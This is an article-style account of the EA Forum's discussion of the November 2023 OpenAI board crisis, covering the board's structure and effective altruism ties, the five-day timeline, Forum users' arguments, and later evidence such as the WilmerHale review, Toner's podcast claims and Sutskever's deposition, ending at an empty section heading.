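# The Effective Altruism Forum's debate on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

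## The firing, the board and its links to effective altruism

The OpenAI board crisis was a five-day struggle for control of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By 22 November he had been reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had held roles in organisations tied to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement works to reduce risks from advanced AI, and its largest funder in that field had once paid for a close partnership with OpenAI. On the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, users argued over whether Toner and McCauley had acted well, how much the affair would harm the movement, and whether people who fear advanced AI should seek influence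 inside the companies that build it.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, and any return above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

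The nonprofit's directors kept control of the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI's investors could not replace a board that displeased them, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. Three days after the firing, Confino (2023) pointed out that Microsoft had put billions of dollars behind OpenAI and still could not tell it what to do. In video testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, McCauley said she had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. She said the structure was meant to resist pressure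 from investors but depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

The independent directors owned no equity, while the subsidiary existed partly to attract staff with equity like a start-up's. The board could legally dismiss a chief executive against the financial interest of nearly everyone who worked for him, but it could not make those people stay. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025 and still controls the business, which is now a public benefit corporation with conventional shares and no cap on returns.

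### Six directors and four votes

In November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

According to the article *Non-profit motives*, the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove a board member, which on a board of six meant four votes. Altman would not vote himself out, and his ally Brockman quit in protest on the day of the firing, so the removal needed the votes of all four other directors. Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman on their own, or even with D'Angelo, and any of the four could have stopped the firing by declining to take part.

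Sutskever's vote matters most for judging how far the firing was an EA decision, because he was a co-founder and an insider with no post in an EA organisation. He testified that he had already been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The board had also shrunk. The day after the firing, Loeber used tax filings and archived web pages to reconstruct its membership in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, and found that three directors had left in the first seven months of 2023. They were Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who was running for president. Nobody had replaced them. Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. The vote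 count alone doesn't support that claim for one director, because four votes are still a majority of seven. If two had stayed, the same four directors would have had only half the votes, and if all three had stayed, they would have been in a minority.

### Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018. In 2021 she became a trustee of Effective Ventures UK, a charity that housed several of the effective altruism movement's central organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, and the careers service 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures UK (2024) dates her resignation to 14 March 2024, so she was still a trustee when she voted to dismiss Altman.

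Toner's closest tie to effective altruism was her former job at Open Philanthropy, the EA-associated funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. She later moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2021) publicly announced her appointment to the board on 8 September 2021. The announcement mentioned her Open Philanthropy job and quoted Altman as "delighted" to have her.

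The two women also sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, by Loeber's account. Loeber called it inappropriate for two of six directors to share so strong an association, because it made their votes predictable and put their independence in doubt. The shared affiliations are documented, but Loeber had no record of how the two had voted before that week, and the affiliations are weak evidence that they were following the same instructions. Two directors who held no such posts also supported the one vote that was publicly known.

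### The Open Philanthropy grant and its board seat

The movement's link with OpenAI began before either woman joined the board. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million. Under the same agreement Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

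Open Philanthropy (2017) was frank that the money was not the main point. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and in particular from the chance to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues". Karnofsky planned to visit the office about once a week and to press for research on alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The funder also disclosed some close personal connections. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (Christiano has since become a director of the OpenAI Foundation.)

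Karnofsky's seat carried real weight for a time, since OpenAI listed only three other directors (Brockman, Sutskever and Altman) after Musk left in February 2018. It is less clear what he did with the position. In the Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed it with him wrote that he had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also warned that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. Forum users still disagree over whether the grant was a mistake.

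Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping her brother start Anthropic, a rival AI company. Toner had joined the board a few weeks earlier, and Loeber inferred from the timing that Karnofsky had picked her for a seat that seemed to belong permanently to Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky may well have suggested Toner, but the evidence that Open Philanthropy had a permanent seat is poor. The 2017 agreement covered three years, after which Open Philanthropy planned to review whether to renew its support. A reader who replied to Loeber's essay objected that the arrangement had lapsed long before, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not forced the board to take her. A Forum user who asked Open Philanthropy reported the same answer. The available evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy had no formal seat after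 Karnofsky left, and that Toner held hers because the other directors had accepted her.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

According to the timeline in Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman on the evening of Thursday 16 November to ask him to join a video call the next day. The board also approached Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about taking over.

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving after a "deliberative review process", in which the board had concluded that "he was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to keep his job, reporting to her; he resigned the same day. The statement included no example of what Altman had said or withheld, and most of the later argument about the board's reasons stems from that omission.

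Over the weekend Altman's allies pressed for his return while the board looked for someone else to run the company. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance and described it as a breakdown in communication. Late on Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff that night, which the New York Times saw, all four directors stood by the firing. Shear wrote that a specific disagreement over safety had not caused the firing, but he did not give the actual reason.

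By Monday 20 November the board was losing control of the company. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research division of their own. OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought the two men back and resigned. The number of signatures rose through the day, so reports of it differ. The first accounts gave about 500 out of roughly 700 staff, and by mid-afternoon Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* put the share above 95 per cent. Sutskever also signed. That morning he had publicly apologised for his part in the firing and said he wanted Altman back.

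The departures of Altman and Brockman left four board members, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a majority after Sutskever reversed his position. But they could not run a company without staff, and negotiations resumed.

The two sides reached a deal on the night of Tuesday 21 November. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) uses that date, four days after the firing, though other accounts give Wednesday the 22nd, a day later. Altman returned as chief executive, but not at first as a director. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chairman of what OpenAI called an "initial" board. He was joined by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had fired Altman to stay. On the 22nd Fortune (2023) was still reporting negotiations over the other three's seats, but Toner and McCauley had both left the board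 by the end of the month. OpenAI also promised an independent review of the events, which the new directors would oversee.

### The EA Forum after FTX

Members of the movement use the EA Forum to publish research, announce jobs and appointments, and argue. Anyone can read it or open an account. Much of the discussion of OpenAI took place in the comments on linkposts, which are posts that link to something published elsewhere so that users can discuss it.

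Users vote posts and comments up or down, and the net score is called karma. Users with more karma cast heavier votes, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote in place of an ordinary one. Posts with high karma stay near the top of the front page for longer, so the first few votes influence how many people see a post. Comments have a second score for agreement, which lets a reader reward a useful comment while disagreeing with it. Karma reflects the views of the readers who voted, with extra weight for established users. Most members of the movement never vote on a given thread, so karma is not a poll of the movement as a whole.

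The users who discussed the OpenAI crisis had already been through one scandal. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been among the best-known effective altruists and had said he was making money to give it away. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. A New York jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Platformer wrote that the movement's reputation had "cratered".

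The damage reached the movement's own institutions, including the charity where McCauley was a trustee. Nick Beckstead, who had helped run Bankman-Fried's grantmaking fund, had to stay out of all the charity's business concerning FTX. He stepped down in August 2023 because this left him too little to contribute, according to *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (Rose and lincolnq, 2023). William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, resigned as a trustee the following month. Gledhill (2024), in *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, wrote that McCauley had also hoped to step down about a year earlier but had stayed to guide the charity through "a trying time". She was therefore still helping it deal with the FTX scandal when her vote at OpenAI started an argument about whether EA faced a second one.

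## What Forum users said during the five days

Most of the argument on the EA Forum took place in three threads. *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (Larks, 2023) linked to the company's announcement on 17 November, the day of the firing, and drew nearly 90 comments (135 karma). *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023) opened a general discussion on 20 November, when OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave (40 karma). *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO "in principle"* (Fermi–Dirac Distribution, 2023) reported the deal for Altman's return on 22 November (55 karma).

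Nobody in the first thread knew why the board had acted. Jackson Wagner (17 November, 18 karma) asked whether this was a move for AI safety that EAs should welcome, or a disaster that would put someone keener on profit in charge. Minh Nguyen (52 karma) copied in a comment from an anonymous Reddit user, supposedly close to OpenAI, who blamed Altman for rushing products to market. Chris Leong (15 karma) read the account's other comments and called them unconvincing.

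On 18 November SiebeRozendal pointed out (47 karma) that two of the four remaining directors had ties to EA. From then on, users also argued about EA itself.

### The case against the board

On 18 November, the user titotal wrote (26 karma) that boards usually give a bland reason for a chief executive's exit, such as a difference of vision, but OpenAI's board had accused Altman of a lack of candour in its public announcement. Titotal argued that the board therefore needed to be able to describe a clear deception to employees and Microsoft, even if it told the public nothing, and that it had mishandled the dismissal if it could not.

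A day later titotal leaned towards the second explanation, because Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told staff that malfeasance was not the reason for the decision. If that was true, titotal wrote (17 karma), the directors had "taken a shot without any ammunition" and had not realised that the other side could shoot back. Boards of very large companies warn their partners before a big decision, explain their reasons plainly and work to win public support. OpenAI's directors seemed to think they could skip these steps. Titotal suspected that such customs exist for good reasons.

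Lightcap was not a good source on the board's reasons, since he said in the same message that the company was still trying to understand them. But the complaint about preparation did not depend on him, because users in Larks's thread were already sharing reports that Microsoft had learned of the firing only moments before the announcement.

Fermi–Dirac Distribution accused the board of failing to think even two steps ahead (19 November, 16 karma), arguing that Altman was so well connected that he could easily start another AI company, or even return to OpenAI by pressing the board to resign. On Manifold, a prediction market where users bet play money, the odds at that point were 50 per cent that he would return as chief executive and 38 per cent that he would start another AI company. He returned three days later. The odds are weaker evidence of what the directors should have foreseen on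 the 17th, because the traders had seen more than a day of backlash. Greg Colbourn replied (9 karma) that Altman would need a few months to set up a new company, and that governments might use that time to regulate.

### Approval and patience

In the most popular defence of the firing (42 karma), andrewpei wrote on 18 November that he was glad the board had acted if it did so because it thought Altman was taking the company in an unsafe direction. Two days later, Emmett Shear said that no specific disagreement on safety had caused the firing, which cast doubt on that condition. Another user, Sharmake, wrote that the news demolished his own earlier theory.

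Ben Chancey had already suggested that both safety and dishonesty could be involved, since Altman might have misled the board about safety commitments he had made. Lukas_Gloor (18 November, 12 karma) imagined a chief executive who keeps promising to take precautions later but never does, and who can plausibly reply each time that he was about to. The directors would then have good reason to distrust him but no evidence that would convince an outsider. This partly answers titotal, who had assumed that if the board had a sound case, it could show it. It would also have given the board a good reason to choose the bland wording.

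Other users objected to passing judgment on so little information. SiebeRozendal told titotal that it was premature, and that he would be surprised if the board had no reasons for acting so unconventionally. His reply received 51 karma, three times the score of titotal's comment. Pablo (23 karma) praised Sharmake for admitting uncertainty, which he said many others in the thread had not done. On 24 November, Pablo told Fermi–Dirac Distribution that there had been no evidence for calling the board "grossly unprofessional", and that the charge now looked wrong as well. On 20 November, John Halstead (12 karma) asked under titotal's comment why anyone would keep putting forward strong views on such bad information.

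It made sense to wait before judging the board's reasons, because almost nobody outside the company had any information about them. Patience was a weaker defence of the board's conduct, which included its silence about those reasons. SiebeRozendal himself had hoped on 18 November that the directors would soon produce evidence of dishonesty. By 20 November, OpenAI's employees were complaining that the board had refused to give them any written evidence.

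### "Another SBF situation"

Kevin Lacker made the harshest comparison. In a comment on *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, he agreed with titotal that the board had made a mess and called it "another SBF situation", referring to Sam Bankman-Fried. He wrote that in both cases some EAs had got control of billions of dollars and used that power irresponsibly. Forum users voted the comment down to −5.

The longest defence of the board in the thread was a reply from a user who doubted that the EA-linked directors had started the affair and thought Ilya Sutskever probably had. The user argued that the directors' duty was to further the nonprofit's mission, and that OpenAI's value of billions of dollars mattered only so far as it served that mission. If the directors had reason to believe that Altman was working against the mission, the user argued, firing him may have been responsible even if it turned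 out badly, and the investors trying to reinstate him were the irresponsible ones.

The reply's most original argument disputed the assumption behind Lacker's comparison that leaving a successful chief executive alone is the cautious choice. The user argued that OpenAI's structure, with a nonprofit board bound to benefit humanity, had worked from the start as a "seal of approval". People who might otherwise have seen a company endangering the world for money and power gave it the benefit of the doubt. The user thought EAs had helped create that protection, partly by getting Elon Musk to think about AI risk. Once the directors no longer trusted Altman, staying silent would have kept lending him a reputation they believed he did not deserve, and he might have used the time to gain more leverage over them.

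The argument is a good one against treating inaction as neutral, but it doesn't show that dismissal was the right remedy. Directors who no longer want to vouch for a chief executive can also resign and say why, which withdraws their endorsement without putting the company at risk but gives up their votes. The argument also doesn't excuse how the board carried out the firing, and the user didn't claim that it did. The user allowed that the directors might have been inexperienced and out of their depth, and that there might have been better ways to handle things. The user would have disapproved if the directors had thought of the firing as a coup rather than an attempt to do their job as well as possible.

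The user accepted one similarity to FTX, that the affair might do serious damage to EA's goals. The two cases have little else in common. Bankman-Fried was a convicted fraudster who had taken his customers' money, while Toner and McCauley held no equity in OpenAI and stood to gain nothing from the vote.

### Two retractions in one morning

A user called JWS tried to reason from the news as it arrived, and had to take back two claims on the morning of 20 November. The board had just told staff in a memo that it stood by its decision. JWS found this odd, because there were "relatively credible" rumours that the same directors were negotiating Altman's return. JWS also noticed that Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator, and concluded that he had taken the job without knowing why the board had fired Altman.

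Linch asked (23 karma) what made the rumours credible, since they could as easily be false or spin from investors on Altman's side. JWS cited a journalist's post, a photograph of Altman wearing a guest pass at OpenAI's offices, and a deleted tweet that hinted at a push inside the company to bring him back. After a report that the board had not been there when Altman visited, JWS withdrew the claim and suggested instead that Mira Murati had been trying to get Altman back while the directors hurried to find their own chief executive.

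The inference about Shear also failed, because Shear had said in the statement JWS was relying on that he checked the board's reasoning before he took the job. JoshuaBlake pointed this out, and JWS struck out that inference too.

In a comment with 17 karma, Halstead told JWS that all this was an overreaction to a situation in which "we basically have no good information". JWS accepted the point but objected to "walk back" as a description of two corrections, and decided to step away from the thread. One belief remained after that morning, that the board's silence was strange and was reducing support for AI safety. This belief didn't depend on rumour, because anyone could see that the board had not explained itself.

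### What the movement stood to lose

JWS was among the first to worry about the consequences for EA. On 18 November (58 karma), JWS warned that EA can be drawn into "one-way fights" without noticing, and that technology workers on Twitter had already turned against it. JWS added that the San Francisco Bay Area, which had been one of the friendliest places in the world for the movement, might become hostile. JWS also expected effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), the view that AI should advance as fast as possible, to stop being a joke and become a real opponent. HenryStanley (20 November, 26 karma) thought the affair looked "pretty bad for EA", especially if the directors never explained themselves.

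Lacker wrote that the EAs on the board had a duty to give their reasons, and that if they had made a mistake they should admit it and step down. His comment ended with a score of −1. Another user replied that Toner and McCauley owed the movement nothing, and that only the people who had appointed them and OpenAI's staff had a right to demand reasons. The user also argued that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant gave ordinary EA donors no claim to an explanation, because the funder took no donations from the public and could spend its money as it liked.

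That seems right about the grant. But by the same standard, OpenAI's staff had a right to reasons, and they were the ones complaining that they had received none. Members of the movement also had a narrower interest than the one Lacker asserted. As a user in the third thread pointed out, the two women sat on the boards of EA organisations, so how they had handled a crisis at OpenAI mattered for those organisations too.

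NickLaing (20 November, 24 karma) offered a speculative case for optimism. He suggested that EAs might have been wrong to try to make AI companies safer from the inside, where market forces were against them. A public break would push them into open opposition to the technology industry, which might do more to slow dangerous development and eventually bring them closer to public opinion. He didn't claim this was likely.

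The tone was gloomier in Salter's thread. Jonathan Yan joked that EA had helped to build one of the most formidable AI research teams and then "handed it over to Clippy", the cartoon paperclip from Microsoft's old office software. JWS called that overly reductive. Lukas_Gloor thought that Altman's plan to join Microsoft cast doubt on his stated motives for building AGI, because Microsoft would be under pressure to race its competitors. MathiasKB suggested that Altman might only be trying to keep his team together, and Lukas_Gloor withdrew most of the criticism within half an hour. Sanjay could not understand why Sutskever had signed the staff letter when the firing must have needed his vote. In a comment with 17 karma, Linch advised being honest with the public about the risks and leaving organisational politics to other people, because he thought it was corrupting and the movement was not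 good at it.

### The title of the third thread

Fermi–Dirac Distribution posted the news of Altman's return under a title that included the words "EAs out of the board". One commenter asked for less tribal phrasing, arguing that nobody knew what had happened and that the title made the directors' identity the centre of the story. Another replied that the phrase was literally accurate and relevant to readers of an EA site.

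The objectors mainly disliked what "EAs are out" implied. One said it made EAs sound as if they wanted their own people on the inside, when they should want anyone sensible who would resist commercial pressure. The defender disagreed, arguing that someone can report that two EAs had left without believing that only EAs can be trusted with safety. A third user proposed naming Toner and McCauley instead. An objector also argued that the phrase was ambiguous, because Larry Summers, one of the new directors, had said in 2017 that he liked EA. Fermi–Dirac Distribution changed the title for that reason.

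A comment under *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend*, a post on the related site LessWrong, discussed the Wall Street Journal's coverage. According to the comment, OpenAI executives had written shortly before the firing, in a Slack channel that included Sutskever, that EA was the real problem and that the company needed to shed its EA associations. The directors' affiliation was therefore part of the conflict, at least for some on Altman's side, and was relevant enough to mention in a title. The title still gave a lopsided account of the deal, in which Sutskever also lost his seat and Adam D'Angelo kept his.

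Users had a similar argument over the word "we". One wrote that in this fiasco "we at least were the good guys", because a chief executive should not control the board that oversees him. Another objected that the directors did not represent EA, that EAs had no agreed view of the affair, and that the board had neglected nearly everyone with a stake in the company. The first user then narrowed "we" to people concerned about AI safety and said the directors had overestimated the strength of their position. The critic was then willing to call the directors good guys as concerned humans but bad guys as board members.

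Someone else in the thread guessed that the directors had deliberately provoked the crisis to bargain for a safer board, but later thought this increasingly unlikely, because the directors had produced no evidence of wrongdoing and much of OpenAI would have moved to Microsoft if it had collapsed. A comment asking whether sexism had played a part fell to a score of −14 within minutes and stood at 1 after 69 votes. One person replied that Toner's willingness to disagree with Altman had mattered more than gender or EA.

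### Semafor's charge and Lovely's reply

Journalists had also made the FTX comparison. Fortune noted on 20 November that both companies had a link to effective altruism, but said OpenAI's case was more complicated. The news start-up Semafor blamed the failed firing partly on EA's "strange detachment from practical expertise". It said three of the six directors, including D'Angelo, had deep ties to the movement, and described Sutskever's views as generally sympathetic to it.

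The journalist Garrison Lovely disputed this in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, which he also shared in a Forum linkpost. He accepted that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to EA and that the board had handled the firing badly. But he found Semafor's evidence on D'Angelo thin. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy. He also sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana and had made some unspecified remarks about AI. None of the long-time EAs Lovely asked considered D'Angelo an EA. Lovely argued that if worrying about AI made Sutskever a sympathiser, it made Alan Turing one too. He also argued that Toner and McCauley's inexperience could hardly explain the whole board's mistakes, because the other two people who fired Altman held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded.

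Lovely wrote, incorrectly, that D'Angelo's name had never appeared on the Forum. Lorenzo Buonanno had raised the same Facebook and Asana connections in Larks's thread on 18 November (22 karma). The error barely affects Lovely's argument, because a shared employer and a board seat are weak evidence of a commitment to EA.

He also criticised Semafor for bringing up Bankman-Fried without disclosing that Bankman-Fried had once been its largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch. Lovely drew almost the opposite parallel with FTX. In 2018 EA-aligned staff at Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, tried to force him out for dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power, so they resigned and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, which kept him on its board until 2019. OpenAI's directors did have the formal power to remove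 a chief executive they had lost confidence in, and they used it, but they could not make the decision last.

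## What later evidence showed about the board's reasons

In November 2023 Forum users often failed to separate whether the board had good reason to fire Altman from whether it handled the firing well. Directors can be right to distrust a chief executive and still remove him so clumsily that he returns within a week, so a clumsy dismissal is weak evidence that they had no case. Over the next two and a half years, a law firm's review, a podcast interview and a lawsuit produced evidence on both questions.

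### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to examine the firing. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings on 8 March 2024, but not the report itself.

WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. It found that the board's statement of 17 November, which accused him of a lack of candour, accurately gave the board's reasons. It also found that the board did not fire him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers.

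The review was more critical of how the board had acted. It found that the directors had rushed the firing without giving key stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the board acted in good faith. The published summary doesn't include that phrase.

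Forum users argued most about the sentence reporting WilmerHale's finding that the board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to at least one headline, the inquiry had cleared him. One user asked whether "did not mandate removal" meant that the firing was "not justified" or only "not required". Another replied that WilmerHale had surely chosen the word "mandate" with care and had not implied that the firing was unjustified. This user added that readers could learn very little from the finding, since boards have so much discretion. The first user came to accept the "not required" reading.

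That reading is better because very little conduct leaves a board no choice but to remove someone. The finding therefore places the firing within the directors' wide discretion, and it leaves open whether a sensible board would have kept Altman.

Some users distrusted the review. One wondered how independent the investigators were, and could not see how they had heard that Altman lied to directors and still found no good reason to fire him. The pseudonymous writer gwern, whose LessWrong summary some Forum users relied on, called the review a whitewash. He complained that OpenAI had withheld the report, that the lawyers had looked only at the firing, and that they seemed not to have given witnesses an anonymous way to come forward.

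The first complaint is fair, because outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed what it heard. The second goes too far, since according to the summary the review also covered wider management and governance issues. A law firm trying to exonerate Altman would have been unlikely to confirm that the board's stated reason for firing him was its real one.

### The argument over the board's silence

On 10 March, Howard (2024) posted *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* (47 karma), which reported Altman's return to the board. A commenter asked what had gone wrong with EA's involvement in OpenAI. One user doubted that anything had, and saw "a difficult situation managed to the best of people's abilities".

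Another user thought the board's silence was its clearest error. This user's best guess was that Altman had told several minor fibs and had said different things to different directors to manipulate them. If so, the directors could have said so. Employees had demanded an explanation, and after talking to a couple of them, the user was fairly sure they really did not know the board's reasons.

The user considered possible excuses for the board's silence. When companies are vague about why a chief executive is leaving, it is usually because both sides have agreed to save face, but OpenAI's board had sacked Altman suddenly and against his will. The directors did not seem to have traded their silence for anything, since they got nothing visible in the final deal. A dangerous technical secret would not explain the silence either, because the directors could have told staff that there was a secret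 without revealing it, and people at OpenAI were used to the idea. The user thought the remaining explanation was that the directors were out of their depth, and perhaps that lawyers had told them to keep quiet. A second user agreed and said the board had lost its legitimacy inside and outside the company through "staggering incompetency".

Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had kept Altman out of the directors' discussions because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". That was a reason to say nothing before the vote, but afterward Altman knew, and the board mainly needed to persuade the staff. The directors may also have wanted to protect Mira Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence and was now running the company. But they could have given examples that did not depend on her, as Toner did six months later.

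### Toner's four examples

Toner gave her account in a podcast interview that she shared on 28 May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She couldn't share every example, but she gave four.

Toner said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. This claim got the most attention and is the weakest of the four. Forum users pointed out that OpenAI had framed ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", and that the underlying model had been available to developers since March. One quoted a report in The Atlantic that employees had bet on how many people would use it, and that the highest guess was 100,000. If nobody expected much, Altman may have had no reason to tell the board. Another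 user replied that it depended on what he did tell the board. Leaving out ChatGPT would be striking if the board was discussing small office matters, and worse if it had asked for product news. In 2026 Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", the Daily Journal reported. That fits a habit of poor reporting better than deliberate deception about ChatGPT.

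Her second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman legally owned. She said he had not told the board that he owned it, while constantly presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. One Forum user found this the most damning of the four examples because it seemed to require active deceit. Altman's ownership also mattered for the board's structure, since only a minority of directors were allowed to have a financial stake.

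Other users cited OpenAI's statement that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund, and that putting it in his name was the quickest way to get started and always meant to be temporary. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. One user did not see how Altman could own the fund without having a financial interest in it, but conceded that everyone might have treated his ownership as a formality. Another still found the arrangement "very sketchy" and recalled that Sam Bankman-Fried had given a similar justification for how he registered his trading firm. A third could not find a public quotation in which Altman denied having a financial interest, as opposed to equity, though someone else remembered him doing so at a Senate hearing.

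OpenAI's explanation, if true, answers the suspicion that Altman was enriching himself. It doesn't address Toner's complaint that he hadn't told the directors, even though a formality of that kind would have taken one sentence to disclose.

Toner's third charge was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so that the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Commenters in the Forum thread barely discussed this charge, although it bears most directly on the board's job. The charge also shows how WilmerHale's finding about safety can be true but misleading. Directors who do not think any product is dangerous may still decide that they can't oversee safety under a chief executive whose reports they don't believe.

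The last example concerned a research paper Toner had co-written that criticised OpenAI. She said that after it was published, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. One Forum user recalled a press report that he had falsely told them McCauley wanted her gone. Toner dated this to late October 2023, when the directors were already seriously discussing firing him, so it can't have started those talks. Sutskever's deposition complicates her account a little. He thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director, and testified that at one point he had supported removing her. There was therefore an honest case for asking Toner to leave, and Altman did nothing wrong by making it, but she accuses him of using falsehoods to do so.

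Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist, where Toner and McCauley had argued that AI companies cannot govern themselves. They rejected Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI, cited the WilmerHale review, and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined. In the passages that a Forum user posted, they addressed only one of her examples, ChatGPT, and repeated the point about the older model. Their good experience of Altman is relevant but limited evidence, because it began after the board had fired him for a lack of candour, when he had good reason to be careful with directors. They had also backed his reinstatement, so they had a stake in that decision being right.

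### What the board could have done first

The user who made the most practical objection in the podcast thread accepted Toner's facts for the sake of argument, but wrote that her account sounded like grounds for opening an investigation. The directors could have obtained written statements from Altman on the points where they suspected him, checked those against the facts, and set him concrete requirements. They might also have voiced their concerns publicly. If all that failed, they could have called for his resignation, and only then chosen between removing him and resigning together. Firing him to the shock of employees and the world seemed so counterproductive to the user that they became sceptical of Toner's later justification and leaned towards alleging bad faith.

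The list is sensible, and WilmerHale had criticised the same omissions. But the comment leaves out the risk of a slow process. The firing needed the vote of every director who supported it. If Altman had learned of an investigation and won over one of them, or got an ally into Toner's seat, they would have lost their majority. Toner said Altman always had an innocuous explanation for each incident, which also makes written questions seem less promising. None of this excuses the board for failing to test its evidence discreetly. But its haste does not suggest bad faith, because people who sincerely distrust their chief executive are at least as likely to rush as people with something to hide.

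### Sutskever's memo

On 1 October 2025 Elon Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, probably at D'Angelo's request. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever had thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he feared leaks. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

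The board had a written case from Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, but he had not checked parts of it with the people involved. He testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo said that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He named several people whom the directors might want to interview, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

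Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be against the mission. By his account, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit's director can hold that view in principle, and Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree. But he thought it was plainly wrong that weekend, and saying it was a poor way to win over executives the board needed.

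Sutskever had reasons to favour OpenAI, since he still held a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. His evidence against Altman is more credible because it ran against his own interest, but his criticism of the other directors calls for a little more caution.

### The Anthropic merger talks

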